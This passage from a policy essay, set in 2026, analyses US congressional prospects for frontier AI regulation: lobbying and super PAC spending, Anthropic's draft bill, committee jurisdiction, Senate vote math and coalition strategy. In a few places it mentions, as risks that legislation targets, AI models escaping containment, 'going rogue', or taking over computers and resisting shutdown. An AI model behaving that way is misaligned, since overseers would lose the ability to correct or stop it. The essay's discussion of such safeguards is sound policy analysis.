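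Congress could prepare for a decline in attention by setting up a permanent body to work on the subject. Solender reports that Ted Lieu privately proposed that Democratic leaders create a bipartisan select committee on AI if the party won the House, which it has now done. Its members would have a reason to keep working on AI after news coverage fell, though the committee might not have the power to send bills to the floor.

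## What lobbying, campaign money and committee boundaries do to a bill

When voters lose interest in a bill, the companies it would regulate keep working on it. Political scientists have found that whoever wants to keep current law, rich or not, starts with an advantage. The evidence for this is much clearer than the evidence for the common belief that technology bills fail because rich companies pay to stop them. Research has found only a weak link between how much money each side has and which side wins.

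### What money buys in Congress

Studies of lobbying often start with famous fights, which are likely to be unusual. *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), by Frank Baumgartner, Jeffrey Berry and colleagues, instead drew its issues from a random sample of registered lobbyists, in which more active lobbyists had a higher chance of selection. The team asked each lobbyist what they had most recently worked on, then followed the resulting 98 issues for up to four years and conducted more than 300 interviews.

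On about 60% of the issues, policy had not changed after four years. When it did change, it usually changed a lot. The two sides' resources, such as lobbying budgets, campaign donations and staff, correlated only weakly with the outcomes. One reason is that rich organizations often oppose each other, as banks and cryptocurrency exchanges did over stablecoin rewards.

Money may still matter. Current law partly reflects earlier fights that rich groups won, and an industry that likes current law gets what it wants whenever no new law passes. The sample also leaves out proposals that nobody lobbied for because they looked hopeless.

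Campaign donations seem to buy access. In *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016), Joshua Kalla and David Broockman report an experiment in which a liberal campaign group asked 191 congressional offices for meetings about a bill. The prospective attendees had all donated to campaigns, but the group's emails mentioned this only to a randomly chosen set of offices and described the attendees to the rest as constituents. The member of Congress or chief of staff took part in a meeting at 12.5% of the offices told about the donations, compared with 2.4% of the others.

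Because the group chose the offices at random, the donations almost certainly explain most of the difference. But the percentages come from only about a dozen meetings with senior people, all arranged by one group, and Kalla and Broockman measured who came to the meetings but not what members did afterwards.

For *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page collected 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 about proposed policy changes and checked whether each change happened within four years. Changes happened about 18% of the time when only one in five affluent Americans supported them, and about 45% of the time when four in five did. Once Gilens and Page accounted for the views of affluent people and interest groups, the views of middle-income people made almost no difference.

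Other researchers questioned this finding, which newspapers took as proof that the United States is an oligarchy. In *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017), Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien found that majorities of the rich and the middle class had agreed on about 90% of the questions. On the 185 where they disagreed, the rich got their way 53% of the time and the middle class 47%. Omar Bashir (2015) showed with simulations that the original method could miss middle-class influence.

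Another figure from Gilens and Page is more relevant to technology bills. Changes that about 80% of the public wanted happened only about 43% of the time, so even support on that scale doesn't make a law likely, whoever is lobbying against it.

### Why stopping a bill is easier than passing one

A bill has to get through a committee and a floor vote in each chamber. The chambers must then agree on one text, and the President must sign it. If the bill has an 80% chance at each of these six steps, its overall chance is about 26%. If opponents persuade one committee chair to hesitate and halve the chance at that step, the overall chance falls to 13%. If supporters instead make one step certain, it rises only to 33%. To get it above 50%, they would have to raise the average chance per step to about 90%.

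In reality the steps affect each other, since a bill that is popular in one chamber is often popular in the other. But as the example shows, a lobbyist can do more with the same budget by opposing a bill than by supporting it, because an opponent can choose the step where the bill is weakest.

The same rules also hinder companies that want a law. In 2025 leading AI developers supported a federal standard that would override state AI laws, and Congress twice dropped the idea. Cryptocurrency exchanges failed to get their market bill through the Senate despite spending far more on elections than AI companies have. So an industry's record of blocking bills is a poor guide to whether it can get one passed.

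### What AI companies spend on lobbying

OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying between July and September 2026. That was 61% more than in the same months of 2025, according to Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*. The three have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026.

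Older technology companies still spend more on lobbying than AI companies. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) puts Meta's total for the same quarter at $5.9 million. That is slightly more than OpenAI ($2.22 million) and Anthropic ($3.53 million) together spent in the first half of the year, according to digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian summary of Financial Times reporting. Google and Microsoft spent about $6.5 million and $5 million in the first half, much the same as in previous years, while OpenAI's spending nearly doubled and Anthropic's nearly tripled.

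Like Meta's totals for 2023 and 2024, these sums cover everything the companies lobbied on, including data centers, government contracts and export controls. Some of the companies want more oversight. The companies can outspend most of their critics, but one of the two main AI networks in the 2026 elections campaigned for stronger rules. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI Action, therefore overstated the imbalance when he told the Project On Government Oversight that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation".

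### Two networks of super PACs

Leading the Future began in August 2025 with around $100 million. Public First followed a few months later to counter it. The table draws on Stan (2026), *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, and Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light regulation and one national set of rules that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards |
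| Prominent donors | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ($25 million each); OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna | Anthropic ($20 million to an affiliated nonprofit); its chief executive, Dario Amodei ($1 million); employees of several AI companies |
| Group for Democrats | Think Big | Jobs and Democracy PAC |
| Group for Republicans | American Mission | Defending Our Values PAC |

*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave money to the nonprofit Public First Action on the condition that none of it be spent on elections. The nonprofit gave nearly $10 million to Jobs and Democracy PAC in the second quarter. Even if none of that came from the restricted money, a large gift for other purposes can free an organization to spend more of its other funds on campaigns.

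The networks' most expensive contest was the June 23, 2026 Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, where Alex Bores, the sponsor of New York's frontier AI law, was a candidate. Leading the Future spent just over $8 million against him. Public First and its allies spent between $15 million and $19 million supporting him, depending on the count.

Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety and promised to pursue much the same rules. In his victory speech, Lasher told both companies that he wouldn't be "taking my cues from either of you". Leading the Future could claim to have defeated a leading supporter of regulation, but the winner supported regulation too. Public First spent about twice as much as its rival but lost. Rogelberg notes that Lasher was already the favorite and had $10 million in help from Michael Bloomberg, the city's former mayor.

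The two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, but by late October, Sledge calculated, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. He thinks they held back because they had realized how unpopular AI had become. In the end, AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate races.

Leading the Future's largest spending on a competitive race in November was in South Carolina, where two of its super PACs spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate. She lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline". Most of the Republicans whom either network supported in the closest races also lost, according to a Fortune tally that Stan cites. Sam Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

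### What the election results can show

Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million in gifts from AI companies and their backers to super PACs and similar groups before the midterms. The center, which campaigns for limits on political money, argues that corporations tend to get the policies they pay for. The November results neither support nor refute that as a general rule.

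Safe races inflate win rates, as they did for the cryptocurrency industry in 2024. In 2026, Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favorite but only 10 of 18 competitive ones, according to *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026). Losses can also understate the effect of spending. Democrats did very well in 2026, and voter anger about data centers helped them in important races, according to *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026). Graham might have lost by more without the $4.8 million.

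Steven Levitt's *Using Repeat Challengers to Estimate the Effect of Campaign Spending* (1994) compares House elections in which the same two candidates faced each other more than once, so that differences in their appeal mostly cancel out. Changes in spending had very little effect on the candidates' share of the vote. But these elections took place long before super PACs existed, and money may matter more in a primary, where voters can't rely on party labels.

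Like the cryptocurrency money spent against Sherrod Brown in 2024, AI money may have frightened politicians it didn't target. That effect would not be visible in election results. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that super PACs are partly trying to send those politicians a signal. Leading the Future's signal was that anyone who pushes for AI regulation without the industry's input will face attacks. If the signal worked, fewer members would sponsor strict bills, and the bills they did sponsor would be weaker.

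There is little sign of this so far. The three main frontier AI proposals since the election would all leave stricter state laws in place, which is the opposite of what Leading the Future wants. But most of the sponsors are Democrats who had just seen the industry's candidates lose. The Republicans whose votes a bill would need may be more worried, particularly about primaries, and Leading the Future still has just over $20 million.

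### The bill Anthropic circulated

A company can also influence Congress by drafting bills for members. Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff argue in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (2006) that lobbyists mostly help members who already agree with them, by supplying information and work that a small congressional staff can't. A member who wants to regulate AI but has no expert drafter might welcome a finished bill, including clauses they wouldn't have thought of.

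The draft bill that Anthropic circulated in October 2026 would have required outside evaluators to assess AI companies for catastrophic risks. But evaluators could have certified themselves, and the Commerce Department could not have set standards for them or defined what counts as a safe model. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI worried that both these evaluators and Illinois's auditors would compete for clients by demanding little.

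To block a dangerous model, the department would have had to persuade a federal court, which would have decided every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. The court would have had to consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode pointed out that the draft didn't require the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

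The draft would also have overridden the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, but not laws on subjects such as children's safety. It would have stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin thought it would probably make such orders harder to get. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute argued that if Congress overrides state safety laws, it should at least create federal rules that can change as the technology does.

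Hashim was very critical of the draft, but said its provisions on company security, models that escape containment, and automated AI research were better than those in the July version of the FRONTIER Act. He and the writer Zvi Mowshowitz thought Anthropic was mainly trying to protect itself from the government. The company had some reason to do so after the order that forced it to withdraw Fable 5 in June.

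Requiring a court's approval would guard against a repeat of that, but it would be slow. The July FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model, and the company could then go to court. Anthropic's draft would require the government to go to court first, and the model would presumably stay in use until the judge decided. Even a few weeks' delay could matter a great deal if the model were helping people make a virus.

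Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the language on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He suggested that later policy proposals would address some of the other objections. The company may well do so, but critics had good reason not to wait, because Congress might not revisit a weak law soon, and under this one neither the states nor the Commerce Department could have filled the gap.

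### How committees claim new subjects

Committees give lobbyists several places to stop a bill. It is often unclear which committee will get a bill on a new technology, because the written rules on jurisdiction are broad and rarely change.

*Turf Wars* (1997), by the political scientist David King, explains how committees gain jurisdiction. When a bill on an unfamiliar subject arrives, the parliamentarian's office chooses a committee based on the bill's text and where similar bills went before. Each decision becomes a precedent. Members who want a subject for their committee therefore hold hearings to build expertise, and word their bills to match what the committee already handles. King found that when the House formally rewrote its jurisdiction rules, it mostly confirmed what committees had already gained this way.

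On this account, committees hold some hearings partly to claim jurisdiction. The Senate Homeland Security Committee and a House Judiciary subcommittee also held hearings on AI in the week of Altman's May 2023 testimony, according to Roll Call's *Lawmakers suggest agency to supervise artificial intelligence* (2023). The members' concern may still be sincere, since AI does affect government agencies and the courts. But a committee that has established a claim to the issue is less likely to let another committee write the law alone.

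Divided jurisdiction can also help a new issue. Adam Sheingate's *Structure and Opportunity* (2006) examines congressional attention to biotechnology, which several committees could plausibly claim, and finds that unclear boundaries gave members openings to raise new issues. A member whose own chair isn't interested may find another committee that is. Blumenthal and Hawley did something like this with AI, using a Judiciary subcommittee to promote licensing and testing while the Commerce Committee handled the bill on the AI Safety Institute.

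Sheingate's evidence is about attention, though, and AI has less trouble getting attention than getting through the rest of the process. Extra committees may help at the start, when sponsors need a hearing, and get in the way later, when each can delay the bill or demand changes. How much they get in the way depends on whether they insist on their jurisdiction. The House Energy and Commerce Committee let the 2018 sex trafficking bill go ahead without holding a markup, while the cryptocurrency market bill needed approval from two Senate committees.

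### Which committees would handle frontier AI

The table shows which committee would probably receive each part of a frontier AI bill, based on what each committee normally handles. The actual referrals would depend on the bill's text.

| Part of the bill | House | Senate |
|---|---|---|
| Safety duties for companies | Energy and Commerce | Commerce |
| Government testing center and technical standards | Science, Space, and Technology | Commerce |
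| Lawsuits and criminal penalties | Judiciary | Judiciary |
| Export controls on models or chips | Foreign Affairs | Banking |
| Testing at Energy Department laboratories | Science, Space, and Technology | Energy and Natural Resources |
| Emergency powers for the Homeland Security Department | Homeland Security | Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs |
| Military and intelligence uses | Armed Services; Intelligence | Armed Services; Intelligence |
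| Annual funding | Appropriations | Appropriations |

In its 2024 roadmap, the Senate AI Working Group kept to the same divisions. It addressed its advice to existing committees, including Appropriations for research money, instead of proposing that one committee write a single bill.

The House splits technology bills between two committees, while the Senate mostly leaves them to one. The Speaker sent the FRONTIER Act to both the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee, but a similar Senate bill would probably go only to Commerce. This makes the Senate process simpler and gives the Commerce chair a great deal of power over it. In 2024 Ted Cruz, who is chair until January, opposed a bill written by Maria Cantwell even though its standards were voluntary. Cantwell is the committee's senior Democrat and would normally succeed him.

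Sponsors can keep a bill out of some committees by omitting provisions those committees oversee. The House Judiciary Committee, for example, would probably claim part of the SAFE AI Act because of its liability clause. Dropping the clause might save months, but the sponsors would lose a protection against a lax Commerce Department.

### The proposal for a Senate select committee

Some senators want a new committee devoted to AI. Ben Ray Luján, a New Mexico Democrat, called for a bipartisan one in September (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). Ruben Gallego also wrote to Senate leaders in favor of one. According to his office, he wanted its work to include national security hearings and studies of AI's effects on workers, children, elections and energy supplies.

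On November 19, the Colorado Democrat John Hickenlooper made AI part of his party's leadership contest. In a letter published by Senator Hickenlooper's office (2026), he asked Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen what they would do about AI as majority leader. He wanted a first-day plan with outside evaluation of models and clear rules for companies, and suggested considering a ban on AI systems that improve themselves. He also proposed a select committee with "the power and resources" to keep up with the technology. The next day, Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026) reported that Senate Democrats were still debating how best to set up guardrails quickly.

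Hickenlooper wrote that the select committee could "complement" existing ones, but he didn't specify whether it could approve bills and send them to the Senate floor. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence has this power, while many other select committees can only investigate and recommend. Giving it to an AI committee would take jurisdiction from Commerce and probably from Judiciary, and David King's research suggests that members of those committees would resist. The new committee would be easier to create without this power, but senators could also ignore its work much more easily.

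A committee without that power could still be useful. It could hire technical staff, question companies about incidents and, if the Senate allowed it, issue subpoenas. It could settle definitions and draft a text that several standing committees would accept. But Schumer's 2023 forums also ended with advice to other committees, which then took months to act. A new committee could repeat that delay, especially if its members spent the first half of 2027 studying the subject when three detailed bills were already available.

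The House has tried this kind of committee at least twice on comparable subjects. In 2007 Nancy Pelosi created a select committee on climate change, but it had no power to approve bills, partly because John Dingell, who chaired Energy and Commerce, defended his committee's jurisdiction. The select committee's chair, Ed Markey, helped write a major climate bill in 2009, but he did so as a member of Energy and Commerce. The House passed the bill 219 to 212, but the Senate never voted on it.

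The select committee on China, created in 2023, couldn't approve bills. Its leaders, Gallagher and Krishnamoorthi, wrote the TikTok bill, which moved quickly because it was narrow and the Energy and Commerce Committee already wanted to act. A select committee on AI could write a bill, but it would still need the support of the Commerce Committee's chair.

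## What a coalition for federal frontier AI rules would need

A frontier AI bill that gets through the Senate Commerce Committee will still need Republican votes on the floor. The number depends mainly on whether President Trump vetoes it.

### The votes in January 2027

Democrats have won 260 House seats and Republicans 173 (Commander, 2026, *Democrats flip House seat, expand largest majority in over 30 years*). Runoffs in Louisiana on December 12 will decide the other two (Skinner, 2026, *Democrats may still win 3 more House seats*). In the Senate, Democrats have 56 seats, including those of two independents who sit with them, and Republicans have 44 (Stevenson, *Democrats Have 56 Senate Seats. Is That Enough?*). The table assumes that every member votes and every Democrat votes yes.

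| What Trump does | House votes needed | House Republicans needed | Senate votes needed | Senate Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supports the bill and signs it | 218 | 0 | 60 | 4 |
| Tolerates it and lets it become law unsigned | 218 | 0 | 60 | 4 |
| Opposes it and vetoes it | 290 | 28 to 30 | 67 | 11 |

Democrats may not all vote for federal frontier AI rules. *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026) predicts that the party will divide because many different types of Democrats won election. House Democratic leaders could lose 42 of their members' votes and still pass a bill. In the Senate, losing three Democrats would raise the number of Republicans needed for cloture from four to seven.

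The first two rows of the table have the same numbers, but Trump's support would make the four Republicans much easier to find, because they would have less to fear from a primary challenger. If leaders expect him to leave a bill unsigned, they shouldn't send it to him just before Congress adjourns, because it might then not become law.

Trump's statements make it hard to say which row applies. In September he acknowledged a need for some regulation but gave no specifics (PBS News, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, 2026). Less than two weeks later he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" (Gold, *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, 2026). He also promised to become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost Congress (Giella, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*, 2026).

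Trump's accord with AI companies provides for internal and external reviews of their technology, according to Scripps News' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). He might be able to claim credit for a bill that wrote those reviews into law. But the administration has said it would rather work with the companies than regulate them, as Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*.

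The gap between four Republican senators and eleven may be smaller than it looks. Sarah Binder, who studies the filibuster, told Stevenson that a bill moderate enough to win four Republicans might attract a dozen or more, because few senators are near the political center. But voting for a bill is easier than defying a president of one's own party. In January 2026 the House failed to override Trump's vetoes of two minor bills that both chambers had passed without recorded opposition.

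Abolishing the filibuster would cut the Senate requirement to a simple majority but would not affect the last row, which is why Independent Voter News' *Will Democrats End the Senate Filibuster?* (2026) suggests that changing the rule may not matter until 2029. The change also looks unlikely for now. Senate Democrats kept Chuck Schumer as leader on December 1 by 38 votes to 12, according to ABC News' *Chuck Schumer elected Senate majority leader, staving off challenge from Van Hollen* (2026). His opponent, Chris Van Hollen, wanted to end the filibuster, while Schumer has refused to commit himself.

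A smaller change to Senate rules could help more. In *Chuck Schumer's Victory Preserves Democrats' Biggest Obstacle*, Mesa describes a proposal by Democrat Jeff Merkley and Republican Steve Daines to cut debate after cloture from 30 hours to 12 and let bipartisan bills pass by simple majority. The proposal needs 67 votes, and its sponsors want a vote before Daines retires in January.

### What counts as a coalition

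Four Republican votes would be enough to pass a bill through the Senate, but the bill's supporters would have to stay together long after the day of the vote. Political scientist Paul Sabatier's *An Advocacy Coalition Framework of Policy Change* (1988) defines an advocacy coalition as people in different positions, such as legislators, officials, researchers and campaigners, who share basic beliefs about a problem and coordinate their work over time. Sabatier thought researchers needed to follow a policy for a decade or more to understand why it changed.

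Sabatier sorted beliefs by how firmly people hold them. "Deep core" beliefs are about general values, such as how far the government should restrict business. "Policy core" beliefs apply those values to one subject, for example that the government, not the developer, should decide whether an AI model is safe to release. "Secondary" beliefs concern details, such as whether developers should have 72 hours or 15 days to report an incident. Members of a coalition can bargain over the details, but they usually have to agree on the policy core.

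By this definition, the groups that defeated the moratorium on state AI laws in 2025 were not yet a coalition for a federal law. They coordinated well, but some wanted strict national rules and others mainly wanted the federal government to leave the states alone.

Shared beliefs may not be enough either. Edella Schlager objected in 1995 that the framework didn't explain why groups that agree would spend money and effort on working together when each could leave the work to the others. A coalition for AI legislation would need someone to pay for lawyers and organizers in years when AI is out of the news.

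### The groups and their aims

The table simplifies, since members of each group disagree among themselves.

| Group | What it mainly wants | Where it may clash with others |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety organizations | Binding standards, independent testing, power to stop dangerous models | With developers over who sets standards; with security officials over slowing down |
| Unions | Limits on workplace surveillance and job losses; a say in how employers use AI | With anyone who wants a bill only on catastrophic risks |
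| Child-safety groups | Rules for chatbots; the right to sue | With developers over liability; with free-speech groups over content |
| Religious conservatives | Protection of children and families; limits on technology companies' power | With progressives over content; some distrust new federal agencies |
| State officials | To keep their power to legislate and sue | With developers over preemption |
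| National-security figures | Government access to models; protection against theft; a lead over China | With safety groups over secrecy and pace |
| Developers | One national standard, predictable procedures, rules that bind rivals too | With most other groups over preemption, and with one another over how strict rules should be |

AI safety, consumer and child-safety groups already agree on policies that could form the core of a bill, and set them out in their September letter to Senate leaders. The Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank, also signed the letter, but no union did. Adding job protections might bring unions in, but it would also send the bill to the committees that handle labor law and give business groups another reason to oppose it.

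State officials would insist that states stay free to pass stricter laws, as the letter requests. They can already act against developers under general consumer law, and eight attorneys general sued OpenAI in October over alleged harm to minors, as Hashim and Irwin (2026) reported in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*.

National-security figures could reassure Republicans that testing would not weaken the country. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads the White House's Super Intelligence Force, which has started work on reporting AI incidents. But he works for Trump and can't join a campaign the President opposes, so former officials may be more useful to a coalition.

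### Narrow or comprehensive, floor or ceiling

The technology laws that passed were narrow, and some narrow AI bills have sponsors from both parties. Giella describes the Stop Rogue AI Act, sponsored by the Republican Mike Lawler and the Democrat Josh Gottheimer, which would have NIST write standards for identifying and monitoring AI agents. Brett Guthrie, the Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee until January, favors requiring a "kill switch" for models that "go rogue", according to *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026).

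A narrow subject doesn't guarantee agreement. The Senate blocked John Kennedy's bill on shutdown mechanisms in September. Bill Gates thinks the debate over kill switches misunderstands the technology, because AI systems can't yet take over computers and resist being shut down. He would rather require monitoring. Neither a kill switch nor a register of agents would do much about a company that uses a dangerous model to speed up its own research. If Congress passed only a narrow bill, members could say they had dealt with AI and move on.

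A comprehensive bill such as the SAFE AI Act could deal with that research, but it has more clauses to object to. Sponsors could shorten it by writing a few duties into law and letting an agency set the detailed standards. Republicans would then have to trust a new regulator, and Democrats would have to trust Trump's Commerce Department to run it.

Preemption divides the possible supporters more sharply. All three current bills set floors, which keeps the support of state officials and most safety groups. Celeste Maloy's sponsorship of the SAFE AI Act suggests that a floor can appeal to some conservatives too. A ceiling would appeal to developers and to Republicans who worry about fifty sets of rules, but it could lose more votes than it gained, and even a net gain might not be enough. Suppose 56 Democrats and two Republicans support a floor. If a ceiling added six Republicans but lost five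 Democrats, the bill would have 59 votes, one short of the 60 it needs.

"One-to-one" preemption, which overrides state rules only where strong federal ones replace them, would be a compromise, and it could soon become more attractive to developers. In November, California officials proposed emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside AI companies, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). If the state adopts strict rules, developers will benefit more from a federal ceiling, but California's members of Congress will have more reason to oppose it.

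### Which bill to use, and whose support to accept

A stand-alone bill gets public markups and a clear vote, but Trump can veto it with little political risk. Vetoing the annual defense bill would be riskier. Congress overrode only one of his ten first-term vetoes, and that was his veto of the defense bill, which he opposed partly because it didn't repeal section 230's protection for websites. The House voted 322 to 87 and the Senate 81 to 13 to override him, because most Republicans wanted the defense bill more than they wanted to please him.

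That makes the defense bill the best hope for AI rules that Trump opposes. But leaders could leave the rules out of the final text, as they did with preemption in 2025, and Republican negotiators could demand this before the bill reached Trump. Supporters could reduce this risk by first passing the text through committee and, ideally, the House, so that leaders would have to explain removing text members had already approved.

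Developers' support could persuade Republicans that a bill wouldn't ruin the industry. FOSTA became easier to pass after large internet companies changed sides. But developers may ask for too much in return. Hashim warned that Anthropic's draft could keep Congress from passing stronger rules for years, at a time when it seemed unusually open to them.

A coalition would be safer starting from what companies have already promised. Giella quotes Sam Altman's commitment to give independent evaluators "employee-like access", which Anthropic had already proposed. A law could require the same of every frontier developer. Companies that had made the promise would find it awkward to oppose the law, which would also stop them from withdrawing access when an evaluator embarrassed them.

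The coalition also depends less on the industry's goodwill than it would have a year ago. Leading the Future, the super PAC network that favors light regulation, reported no new donations in the third quarter of 2026, while safety groups became a major source of campaign money. But much of the money on the safety side came from Anthropic and its employees, and the coalition might lose that support if it opposed a bill that Anthropic wanted.

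### When the rules should start, and whether to wait

The SAFE AI Act's 18-month delay may be too long. Hashim and colleagues report some estimates that AI could be training more capable successors by itself as early as next summer.

A regulator that began work without standards or technical staff would probably either approve everything or delay models for no good reason. Congress could avoid some of this by staggering the dates when requirements take effect. Developers could start reporting serious incidents within 90 days of the law's enactment, since California already requires this. Formal evaluations could wait until the government had written standards for them.

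Delay also has a political advantage. Nobody knows which party will run the Commerce Department after January 2029, so both parties have a reason to give it powers they would accept the other party using.

Supporters could also wait for a crisis before pushing for a vote. Ordinary public concern may not win the votes of the 67 senators and 290 representatives needed to override a veto, but a visible disaster might. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI told Giella that 81% of voters in his group's poll wanted candidates who support AI safety. However, *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) cites a New York Times/Siena poll in which fewer than 0.5% named AI or data centers as the most important issue for their vote. Republicans who oppose a bill therefore have little reason to fear losing their seats over it.

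Frontier AI rules are meant to prevent a disaster, which might do irreversible damage. If Congress waits for one, members might also pass whatever text is available the week after, however bad. Both are reasons to prepare a bill now, as the sponsors of the oil spill bill did before the Exxon Valdez ran aground. The main risk of forcing an early floor vote is that it could turn AI safety into a party dispute. Republicans who had voted against a bill would find it harder to support it after a crisis.

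### One route through 2027

Suppose sponsors start with a bill of moderate scope. It would require incident reports, published safety plans and independent evaluations, and let the Commerce Department briefly suspend a model in an emergency, subject to quick court review. Stricter state laws would remain in force. The dates below are illustrative, and the vote counts assume full attendance.

| Time in 2027 | Step | Votes needed | Likeliest failure |
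|---|---|---|---|
| January to April | House Energy and Commerce and Science committees hold markups | A majority in each | Democrats divide among rival bills |
| May | House debates the bill under terms set by the Rules Committee | 218 | Leaders give priority to other issues |
| May to July | Senate Commerce Committee holds a markup | A majority | The chair wants different terms, or every Republican votes no |
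| September to October | Senate votes on the bill, or on adding it to the defense bill | 60 for cloture | Only two or three Republicans agree |
| November | Both chambers settle one text | A majority in the House and 60 in the Senate | Negotiators drop the AI rules from the defense bill |
| December | Trump signs or vetoes it | None if he signs; 290 and 67 if he vetoes | Republicans uphold his veto |

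The House could move first because Democrats won't need Republican votes there. Narrow majorities let small groups within a party "wield a lot of influence", as the political scientist Michele Swers told Lee (2026) in *Democrats Have Secured the Largest House Majority in More Than 30 Years*. A majority this large makes it easier for leaders to pass a bill despite a few holdouts. Democratic leaders would still be wise to win some Republican votes in committee, since a party-line bill would have little hope of getting 60 votes in the Senate.

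In the Senate, Maria Cantwell, the likely chair of the Commerce Committee, would probably insist on strong enforcement, as she did with the 2022 privacy bill. That could improve an AI bill or delay it. Floor time may also be scarce at first. Mesa reports that Schumer's plan for his first 100 days, which would end around mid-April, covers health care, tariffs and some unspecified bipartisan issues.

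This bill is most likely to fail on the Senate floor. Four Republicans who are due to remain in the Senate have written or negotiated AI bills: Josh Hawley, Kennedy, Todd Young and John Thune. Cloture would need four Republicans, but these four have wanted different things. Hawley has supported mandatory testing, Kennedy a shutdown mechanism and Young voluntary standards. Thune's talks with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar appeared far from a deal in October, according to Hashim and Irwin. Sponsors might have to find Republicans outside this group, or give up a clause that some Democrats care about.

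Overriding a veto would then require seven more Republican senators and about 30 House Republicans. At least six House Republicans have recently sponsored an AI safety bill or signed September's letter asking House leaders to act: Jay Obernolte, Scott Franklin, Brian Fitzpatrick, Maloy, Nathaniel Moran and Lawler. Even if all six were in the next Congress and willing to defy Trump, the coalition would need around two dozen others.

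The day after the election, Hashim (2026) judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that strong AI legislation had become much more likely. That seems right, but such legislation was very unlikely before, and a law by the end of 2027 is still less likely than not. A stand-alone law passed over Trump's veto would be a considerable surprise. Sponsors would also have 2028, since the new Congress lasts until January 2029, but both parties would be busy with a presidential election that year.

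### When passing no law is the better result

Some people who take AI risks seriously think Congress should not legislate yet. David Collingridge described the underlying problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, regulators could change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, people and companies depend on it, and changing it is expensive. Legislating early therefore gives regulators more control but leads to more mistakes.

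Mistakes in AI law could be serious. A computing threshold might miss some dangerous models, and licensing might shut out small competitors. Tests that look rigorous in 2027 might be useless for the models of 2029. Congress would find a bad law hard to correct, because a repeal would have to pass through the same committees and get 60 votes in the Senate.

Delay has improved some bills, such as the Kids Online Safety Act, and the failure of the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws was good for anyone who wanted protection from AI risks. A coalition should be prepared to vote against a weak bill that overrides stronger state laws, even if it has "AI safety" in its title.

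The argument for waiting is weaker when a rule mainly produces information. If developers had to report serious incidents and let independent evaluators test their models, Congress would learn what stricter rules should say, and a mistaken requirement would do fairly little harm. The argument is stronger for licensing or limits on the growth of capabilities, which could do more good but also more harm if officials used them badly.

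Congress could set those stronger powers to expire after, say, four years, so that members would have to review them. This would make a bad rule easier to remove, but it would also let as few as 41 senators end a good one by blocking its renewal.
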